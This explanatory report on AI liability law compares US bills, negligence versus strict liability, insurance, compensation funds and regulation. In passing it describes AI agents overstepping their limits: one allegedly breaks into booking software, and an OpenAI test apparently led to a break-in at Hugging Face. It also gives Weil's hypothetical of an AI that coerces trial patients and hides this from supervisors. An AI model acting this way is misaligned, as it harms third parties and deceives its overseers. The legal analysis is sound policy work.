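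The SAFE AI Act goes further and would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. On that description, a claim depends on what the model did and whom it harmed, so a victim would not have to prove that a human intended the attack. The rule would not help a family like the Raines, because their son was a user rather than a third party.

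Compensation is a small part of the bill. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) emphasises safety requirements, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Most measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said in November that the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

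### Bills in Vermont and Florida

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) copies much of the AI LEAD Act's structure but leaves out strict liability. Monique Priestley, the lead sponsor, introduced it with seventeen House cosponsors. Victims could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises. They would always have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. For a design claim, they would also have to show that a practical alternative design existed that would not have made the product much less useful.

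Under the bill, the court presumes that a product is not defective if its developer tests and audits it in line with industry best practice, reduces foreseeable risks as far as possible, discloses the remaining risks and keeps a detailed record for the attorney general. Products that children are likely to use must also come with studies of their effect on children's development. The victim can still rebut the presumption.

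This presumption reverses the one Hilbert favours, which would make the company disprove a defect. It gives developers reason to test and keep records, which victims could use as evidence. But the standard for protection is only as demanding as the industry's best practice. If no developer tests its chatbots in very long conversations, a company might qualify without doing so. Victims could also still sue under ordinary product liability law, where the presumption would not apply, so developers would gain less certainty than they might expect.

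One clause needs rewriting because, read literally, it requires the victim to prove that the developer took foreseeable misuse into account, which would be evidence of care. The drafters presumably meant to require proof that the developer did not.

Florida considered a narrower bill that would have required parental consent before a child could open an account with a companion chatbot, and would have let children sue companies that knowingly or recklessly broke the rules. Proving that a company skipped a consent check is much easier than proving that a conversation caused a suicide. The state Senate passed the bill in March 2026, but the House did not take it up during the regular session.

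### Proposals to protect developers

Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect an AI developer from civil liability when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes a mistake. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of how it trained and tested the model and what instructions the model was meant to follow. It would also have to explain the product's limits to professionals and update the information promptly. A developer that acted recklessly or dishonestly would lose the protection.

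Suppose an AI tool misses a tumour on a scan and the delay costs the patient $1 million. If a careful doctor would have noticed the tumour, the doctor or their insurer pays. If the doctor reasonably relied on the tool, nobody was careless in the treatment, the developer is protected, and the patient bears the whole loss. As the tools improve, it will be reasonable to rely on them more often, so patients could bear more of the cost.

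The case for the bill is still reasonable. Professionals have training, licences and insurance, and they know the patient or client. They can use a tool more safely if they know how it was tested, but developers often keep this secret. A court could obtain the same information, but only after someone had been hurt. The exchange would be fairer if the developer remained liable for errors that a competent professional could not have detected. The bill has not passed, and Lummis is retiring in January.

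SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in 2026, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for certain disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. A developer would be protected only if it had published its safety plan and a report on its models, and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, while Anthropic opposed it.

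Vermont's bill would protect a developer only if it followed good safety practices, and a victim could still try to prove a defect. Under the Illinois bill, publishing a plan would be enough to defeat a claim for ordinary negligence. A developer could publish a weak plan, or follow a good one carelessly, and still owe the victims nothing. A duty to publish is useful because it lets outsiders criticise the plan, but it is a poor substitute for liability.

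### Federal bills that would override state law

Congress could also limit liability by overriding state laws (preemption). In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September senators were negotiating a bill that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

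The effect on victims depends on which laws Congress overrides. If it overrode only laws written for AI, Californians would lose AB 316 and Coloradans would lose their new fault-sharing rule, but both could still sue for negligence. If it also overrode ordinary liability law without creating a federal right to sue, some victims would have no claim at all. A federal law that Congress passed to regulate Medicare, not algorithms, overrode several of the state-law claims against UnitedHealth.

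The best argument for a federal override of state laws is that a developer offers the same model in every state. If one state required developers to report possible threats to the police and another treated such reports as a breach of privacy, a developer could not serve both in the same way. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has been slow to replace them. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen in urging senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

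Recent bills have moved toward the critics' position. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills on advanced AI now overrides stronger state laws. One of the three is Trahan's own revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states adopt stronger protections.

### The case for limiting liability

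Companies want to know in advance what they might owe. A developer that faces different rules in 50 states cannot easily price its product or buy insurance. Legal certainty is a good reason for a clear national rule, but not for low damages. Durbin and Hawley also appeal to legal certainty, since their bill lists unpredictable liability among the problems it is meant to solve.

Another concern is that developers will withhold useful products. Suppose each use of a medical AI tool is worth $100 to patients, earns the developer $10 and causes an average of $15 of harm. The tool is worth having, but if the developer has to pay for all the harm, it loses $5 on each use and may withdraw the tool. This can happen because much of the benefit, like an external cost, falls to people other than the developer.

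The usual answer to the concern about lost benefits is that the developer can raise its price. A price of $20 would cover the harm the tool causes and still be a bargain. The concern is most convincing for open models, which anyone can download and run, because their developers cannot charge for each use, monitor users or switch the models off.

The AI LEAD Act makes no exception for open models. A developer would not be liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but a change would not qualify as substantial if the developer could reasonably have anticipated it. Developers know that some users remove the safeguards from open models, so a victim could argue that the removal was foreseeable. The risk of liability would give developers a reason to make safeguards harder to remove, but it might also lead them to stop publishing models that researchers and small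 companies depend on.

Opponents also worry about China. At the Senate hearing on rogue agents in September 2026, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said the United States must continue to innovate and not fall behind. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the wider economy. Lawsuits do take up money and engineers' time, and a Chinese laboratory that never sells to Americans would not face the same burden.

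But the liability rules would apply to harm in the United States, wherever the developer was based. Under the AI LEAD Act, foreign developers would have to appoint an American representative before offering a product there. If a Chinese developer could not be brought to court, the American company using its model might have to pay instead. This would give American developers an advantage with cautious customers, who would be less likely to have to pay in the developer's place. The effect on military research is harder to judge, but most of these proposals concern damage to private people and companies.

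### Strict liability or negligence

Several of these bills leave open whether a developer should pay only when it was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he adds that negligence law can still lead companies to improve their testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Victims would have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or protecting its model, which is hard while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means.

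Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, thinks proving fault may be easier than it looks. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact without examining the software. She thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to carry primary responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy the models should share it when their choices add to the harm.

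At the September hearing, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University praised the flexibility of ordinary liability law, but he wants Congress to add to it. He suggested strict liability for deaths and serious injuries, and a right for consumers to sue under the federal hacking law, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

Calo and Ohm do not necessarily disagree, because Calo predicts what judges will do and Ohm recommends what Congress should do. If Calo is right, strict liability will come only from legislators.

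A hypothetical case based on an incident in Australia helps compare the two rules. According to Axios, a man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and gave him another customer's place. Suppose a similar agent corrupts a booking company's records, and the repairs cost $300,000. The agent's developer did the same testing as its competitors. Across all the developer's users, such break-ins happen 100 times a year and cost third parties a total of $30 million. Better monitoring, which no company in the industry uses, would cost $5 million a year and prevent half of the break-ins.

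Under strict liability, the developer buys the monitoring because it saves $15 million in damages. It also pays for the 50 break-ins that remain.

Under negligence, following common practice would help the developer but would not settle the case, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held that a tugboat company had been careless not to carry working radios, which could have warned of a storm, although few tugboats had them. By the same reasoning, a developer that refused to spend $5 million to prevent $15 million of harm would be negligent. If victims could easily prove this, the developer would buy the monitoring under this rule too, but the strangers would bear the other $15 million.

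In practice, the booking company would have to show that an untried safeguard would have stopped this particular break-in. If proving this cost $200,000 in expert and legal fees, and the company had an even chance of recovering its $300,000, it would spend more than the $150,000 it could expect to win. It would therefore not sue, so the developer would owe nothing and nobody would buy the monitoring. Lior's approach could help, because an agent that hacks a computer to book a fitness class looks as faulty as a car that runs a red light. But the developer might reply that the user had told the agent to do whatever it took to get a place.

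The liability rule also affects whether the developer offers the agent at all. Suppose the agent earns the developer $10 million a year after monitoring costs but causes strangers $15 million in losses. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $5 million, so it would have to raise its price, restrict what the agent can do or withdraw it. Under negligence, it could keep the $10 million and leave strangers with the $15 million loss. Withdrawal would be the wrong result if users gained much more than that from the agent, but many of them would then probably pay a higher price.

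The table shows how the booking company's claim might go under the main laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Main obstacle for the booking company | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law, with California's AB 316 | Proving that common practice was careless; courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss | Uncertain |
| AI LEAD Act | The bill gives companies no clear right to sue | Probably no compensation |
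| AI Agent Accountability Act | Proving that the safeguards were unreasonable | Depends on how courts treat common practice |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Showing that the agent's action was unintended | Probably compensation |
| Vermont's H.792 | A presumption of no defect, if common practice counts as best practice | Probably no compensation |
| Ohm's strict liability | Nobody was seriously injured or killed | No compensation |

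The case for strict liability is stronger when the victim is a stranger. A user can choose a safer product, read a warning or decline to use an agent for a risky task. The booking company could protect its system better, but it could not choose the agent, limit what it was allowed to do or benefit from using it. A negligence standard is easier to defend for harm to adult users, who accept some risk in return for a useful product. A legislature that applied strict liability only when an agent enters or damages a stranger's system would make developers pay for the break-ins but not for every bad answer a chatbot gives.

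## Losses too large for any company to pay

A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If a firm with $200 million in assets causes a $1 billion loss, a court can order it to pay the full amount, but the victims will still be $800 million short. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a firm also takes too little care beforehand, because it knows it will never have to pay for the whole loss.

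### Why full liability may not be enough

In the first section's testing example, a firm could spend $20 million to cut the chance of a $1 billion failure from 10% to 5%. Suppose courts always hold the firm liable for the whole loss, but it has only $200 million. Testing would lower the amount it expects to pay from $20 million to $10 million. Since the firm would save at most $10 million by spending $20 million, it skips the test, even though testing would prevent $50 million of expected harm. The test would be worth its price only to a firm with more than $400 million to lose.

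The firm may also launch a product it should have abandoned. Without the test, the expected harm is $100 million. If the product's only benefit is the $50 million the firm earns from it, launching it does society more harm than good. The firm launches it anyway because it expects to pay only $20 million.

The firm has little reason to buy insurance either. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $100 million, and $80 million of that would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

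Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A firm with $300 million is in the same position as the firm in the first section that expected to pay 30% of any loss. It would skip the test under strict liability but pay for it under negligence if courts could tell whether it had been careful, which is often hard with AI.

### Which companies can pay

The largest AI developers no longer fit this example. A company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, would gain by running the test. Its market value reflects the profits investors expect rather than cash it holds, so a disaster could destroy much of it. But even after a 90% fall, Anthropic would be worth $175 billion, enough to pay for most accidents.

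Some disasters could cost far more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, about nine times Anthropic's value. If a developer's model helped terrorists cause a similar pandemic, victims could recover only a small part of their losses. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not fully covered even the $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

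Small deployers can be judgment-proof at much smaller losses. A start-up with $2 million in the bank can run agents that do $50 million of damage to other companies' systems. A small laboratory that gives its model away has a similar problem because it has no sales revenue to set aside for accidents.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to charge AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He writes in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages in near-miss cases, where an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more.

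Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. The companies responsible would pay that $2 billion in punitive damages, so each patient would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

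*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula. In simplified notation, each victim's punitive award is *N* × (*c*/*C*) × (*e*/*E*). *N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, *c* is the victim's own loss, and *C* is the total loss that the developer should have expected to compensate. *e* measures how closely the victim's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk, and *E* is the average of *e* across all the injuries. If precautions that halved the victim's expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, *e* is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, *e* is 0.2.

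Suppose the system deceived only 50 of the patients and injured the other 50 through an ordinary dosing error, with *e* at 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the error. The average *e* is 0.6, so each deceived patient would receive about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the company now saves more by preventing deception than by preventing dosing errors.

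American law does not currently allow this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to let them greatly exceed compensation. In Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation, far above the three-to-one limit proposed in *Benavides*. Weil acknowledges in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his research, that no court has based punitive damages on harm that never happened. He therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route.

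Critics also doubt that a jury could tell a 0.2% risk of catastrophe from a 0.02% risk. In the example, using the lower figure would reduce the punitive damages from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, at least implicitly, and must do so before they have seen how the system fails. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator can require an inexpensive precaution without knowing the risk precisely, whereas a jury has to settle on a number.

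Near misses may also be too rare. If only one such deployment in ten produced a near miss, a company that paid $2 billion per near miss would expect to pay only $200 million per deployment. Weil's formula can correct for this by raising the award to $20 billion, because *C* is the loss the company should have expected. But few companies could pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil accepts that his method fails when a danger gives no warning.

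In a discussion below his summary, Weil concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. The last fraction in the formula is meant to discourage this, but it depends on a jury knowing which precautions reduce both risks.

The break-in at Hugging Face resembles the cases Weil has in mind. If a jury had estimated that OpenAI's test had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion catastrophe, the punitive damages would have been $100 million. That is more than six times the highest estimate of the cost of OpenAI's own investigation. Hugging Face has not sued, but it might have if it could have won $100 million.

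### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026 a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI published a template for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would classify the development of the most powerful models as an abnormally dangerous activity, as the law already treats blasting with explosives. Developers would be strictly liable for a catastrophe, which the bill defines as any of the following:

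- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The bill counts deaths and injuries across all of a developer's models, whether they happen in a single event or over twelve months. Read literally, it would cover 100 suicides caused by ChatGPT within a year, although the families would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused them.

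In that situation, the developer would owe nothing under the Act for 99 deaths but $500 million for 100, at $5 million per death, so it would have a strong reason to dispute the cause of a single death. If fewer than 100 people died, their families would have to rely on existing law. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses similar thresholds to protect developers.

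The model bill applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, and to companies that control how those developers build their models. A developer could not avoid liability just by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with no money. If several such developers contributed to a model, each would be liable for the whole loss. Anyone who publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by modified versions.

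Deployers, users and universities would be exempt from the Act but not from other laws. Developers could not use contracts to pass the Act's costs on to them. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) justifies this by arguing that smaller firms can do little to test or fix the models they buy. The argument is less convincing when a deployer knowingly gives an unreliable agent control of a power station.

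The bill's main weakness is that it does not require developers to have insurance or a minimum amount of money. Making several developers liable for the same loss helps, but Weil estimates that joint liability increases the amount victims can collect by less than a factor of ten. The bill's rule is good, but if a developer can pay only a fraction of the damage, the rule would change its behaviour much less than the drafters hope.

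### What insurers cover

Insurance could pay for losses that a company cannot, but many insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and professional policies, which cover mistakes in the policyholder's work.

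Many other policies do not mention AI. A company may assume that such a policy covers AI and later find that its insurer disagrees. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the wording of the new exclusions to cause disputes too. Suppose a restaurant uses a chatbot to write its menu, the menu leaves out an allergen and a customer falls ill. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, although a careless cook could have made the same mistake. If the insurer wins and the restaurant can't pay, the customer bears the loss.

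Insurers also lack the records they need to set a price. Decades of claims let them estimate how often houses burn down, but AI products are new and change every few months. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says that ordinary cyber-security controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). She has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it is even roughly right, insurers cannot simply reuse their existing checklists.

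Even with better records, insurers would still face the risk of many clients having losses at once. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and it would get more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 500 years. If all the clients use the same AI model and one fault would affect them all, the average is still $10 million, but each year the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. It must either keep far more money in reserve and charge clients for doing so, or limit what it will pay.

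Specialist insurers are starting to cover AI risks that other insurers exclude. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes a start-up that plans to monitor all of a client's agents, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. This should encourage clients to take care, because the insurer can see what they do. But the $10 million it raised will not pay for many large accidents.

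Even the biggest AI developers have had limited insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a market for AI insurance. More liability would increase demand for this insurance, but it could deter insurers from offering it. Ryan, Vance and Boley (2026), in *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*, advise underwriters to consider AI-specific terms because states are giving people new rights to sue.

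### Making insurance compulsory

A legislature could require AI companies to carry insurance, as most American states require of drivers. If the firm with $200 million had to buy $1 billion of coverage, a fair premium would be $100 million without the test and $50 million with it. The test would cost $20 million and reduce the premium by $50 million, so the firm would run it.

This depends on the insurer being able to check whether the firm tested. If the insurer cannot, it charges the same premium either way, and the firm has no reason to test because the insurer pays for any accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance may then be worse than requiring a firm to have a minimum amount of its own money.

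A minimum-asset rule has a different drawback. If the law required every firm to hold $1 billion in assets, it would exclude a careful firm that could pay for the harm it was likely to cause but not for the worst case. But Kim and Koh found in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties can be the best policy when their care affects the size of an accident instead of its probability. An AI developer can influence both, for example by limiting how many agents it runs at once.

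Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money. This would give the decision to release to someone more cautious than the developer. But while insurers still exclude AI, the requirement could amount to a ban for all but the richest companies.

### Three American compensation schemes

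Pooled funds can pay for losses that no single insurer will accept. Hilbert suggests three possible models for AI: nuclear insurance, the vaccine injury fund, and the Superfund programme for cleaning up polluted land.

| Scheme | Who pays in | Who can claim | Caps | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents (Price-Anderson Act) | Reactor operators: $500 million of insurance per site, then up to about $158 million per reactor after an accident | Members of the public with injuries, property damage or other covered losses | About $16 billion per accident | Victims, unless Congress votes for more money |
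| Vaccine injury fund | Vaccine makers, who pay a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents and pass it on in the price | People with a serious injury from a covered vaccine, or their families | $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death, but none on medical costs | Injured people and their families |
| Superfund | Polluters, plus taxes on oil and chemicals and general public money | Governments and others who pay for a clean-up, but not people who fall ill | Usually none on clean-up costs; $50 million for damage to natural resources | Taxpayers, if no polluter can pay; residents, for their own illnesses |

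Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every reactor operator in the United States helps pay for a serious accident at any one of them. This gives operators a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects plants and shares lessons among them.

But a pool with equal shares also protects a careless member. If ten AI developers shared a $100 billion loss equally, the one that caused it would pay $10 billion and its nine competitors would pay the other $90 billion. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI mainly because it caps what the responsible company owes. He argues that the cap is more defensible for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe, while nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. A better version for AI would make the responsible developer pay as much as it could and use the pool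 only for the rest.

The vaccine fund is better at compensating people than at deterring carelessness. People with certain injuries can be compensated without proving that the vaccine caused them, unless the government shows that it didn't. Hilbert notes that about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding on the cause. But a careful manufacturer pays the same tax as a careless one, so safety depends on regulators, who test vaccines before approving them.

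A similar fund could help families like the Raines without years of litigation. A levy of $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would raise $900 million, enough to pay $5 million for each of 180 deaths. Someone would first have to decide which deaths to attribute to a chatbot, and a generous rule would make the company pay for many deaths that its chatbot did not cause.

Superfund puts more of the cost on those responsible. Polluters are strictly liable, and courts usually hold each one liable for the whole clean-up unless it proves the damage is divisible. If no polluter can pay, the public does. This is a promising model for break-ins by AI agents. A fund could quickly pay for a victim to check and rebuild its systems, then recover the money from the developer. It would have helped the dozens of organisations that OpenAI warned about its agents, because most of those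 organisations probably lost too little to justify a lawsuit.

### Losses that nobody can recover

Some losses would go uncompensated even if every developer had unlimited money. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives election interference and damage to public information as examples. If false stories written by AI make voters distrust a fair election, the whole country is worse off, but no voter can show a particular injury and put a price on it.

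Disruption can also cost many people a little each. If an AI agent stopped a payment network for a day and ten million people each lost $50, the total loss would be $500 million. The people affected would bear most of this themselves, as they do with other small, purely financial losses. The model bill might cover the disruption as damage to critical infrastructure, but it is unclear whether people could claim such losses under it. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit enormous liability because they consider it unfair.

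Other harms have too long a chain of causes for liability to cover. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds by releasing its next system less cautiously. If that system hurts someone, no court would hold Meta liable for speeding up the race. He therefore accepts that open models may need direct regulation.

Weil also points out, in *The limits of liability* (2024), that a court's judgment may be worthless if the developer has few assets in the country where the harm occurred. If a Ghanaian court ordered an American developer with no property in Ghana to pay a hospital $50 million, the hospital would have to ask an American court to enforce the award, and the developer could argue that the Ghanaian court had no authority over it. Facebook's moderators in Kenya spent more than two years fighting a similar argument before any court could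 rule on their injuries.

A treaty under which countries enforced each other's judgments would help, but the United States and China would have to agree to it. Read literally, the model bill would also let victims in Ghana sue in an American state, because it covers any catastrophe caused by an AI model that was available in that state. However, judges might refuse to apply a state law to harm abroad.

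Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and when they do pay, the money comes from taxpayers, as it did in the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals. Weil therefore expects liability to have little influence on officials. If a government took over a leading AI laboratory, liability would restrain the laboratory much less.

### Regulation before the harm

A safety rule can work even where no victim could sue or collect damages. A regulator could require the firm with $200 million to run the $20 million test, whether or not the firm could pay for an accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues want both regulation and liability, but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Liability is still useful because regulators can fall behind the technology or become too close to the industry.

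Shavell identified two limits to this approach. A regulator has to know which precautions to require. A firm that follows the rules also does not pay for the remaining harm, so it may do too much of a dangerous activity. Weil adds that rules make companies adopt known safeguards but give them little reason to invent better ones.

The main objection to regulation is that it can keep useful products from the public. Weil blames strict rules for almost entirely stifling nuclear power in the United States, although nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas. Other causes, such as high construction costs, also held it back, but the example shows that a rule can reduce one risk and leave people with a greater one. LawAI, a research institute, argues that requiring approval before release is especially hard when experts disagree about the risk. Liability does not require them to agree,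 because a court acts after the harm has occurred.

The strength of the objection depends on what the rule costs. Suppose a regulator delays a product for a year, which costs its users $20 billion, and the worst possible accident would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worthwhile only if it makes the accident at least two percentage points less likely, and experts could argue for years about whether it does. A $20 million test would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability by just one in 50,000.

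The case for regulation is therefore strongest for inexpensive precautions, such as monitoring agents and keeping dangerous tests off the internet, that guard against very large losses. A rule requiring OpenAI to use its existing monitoring software on the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in would not have kept any product from the public.
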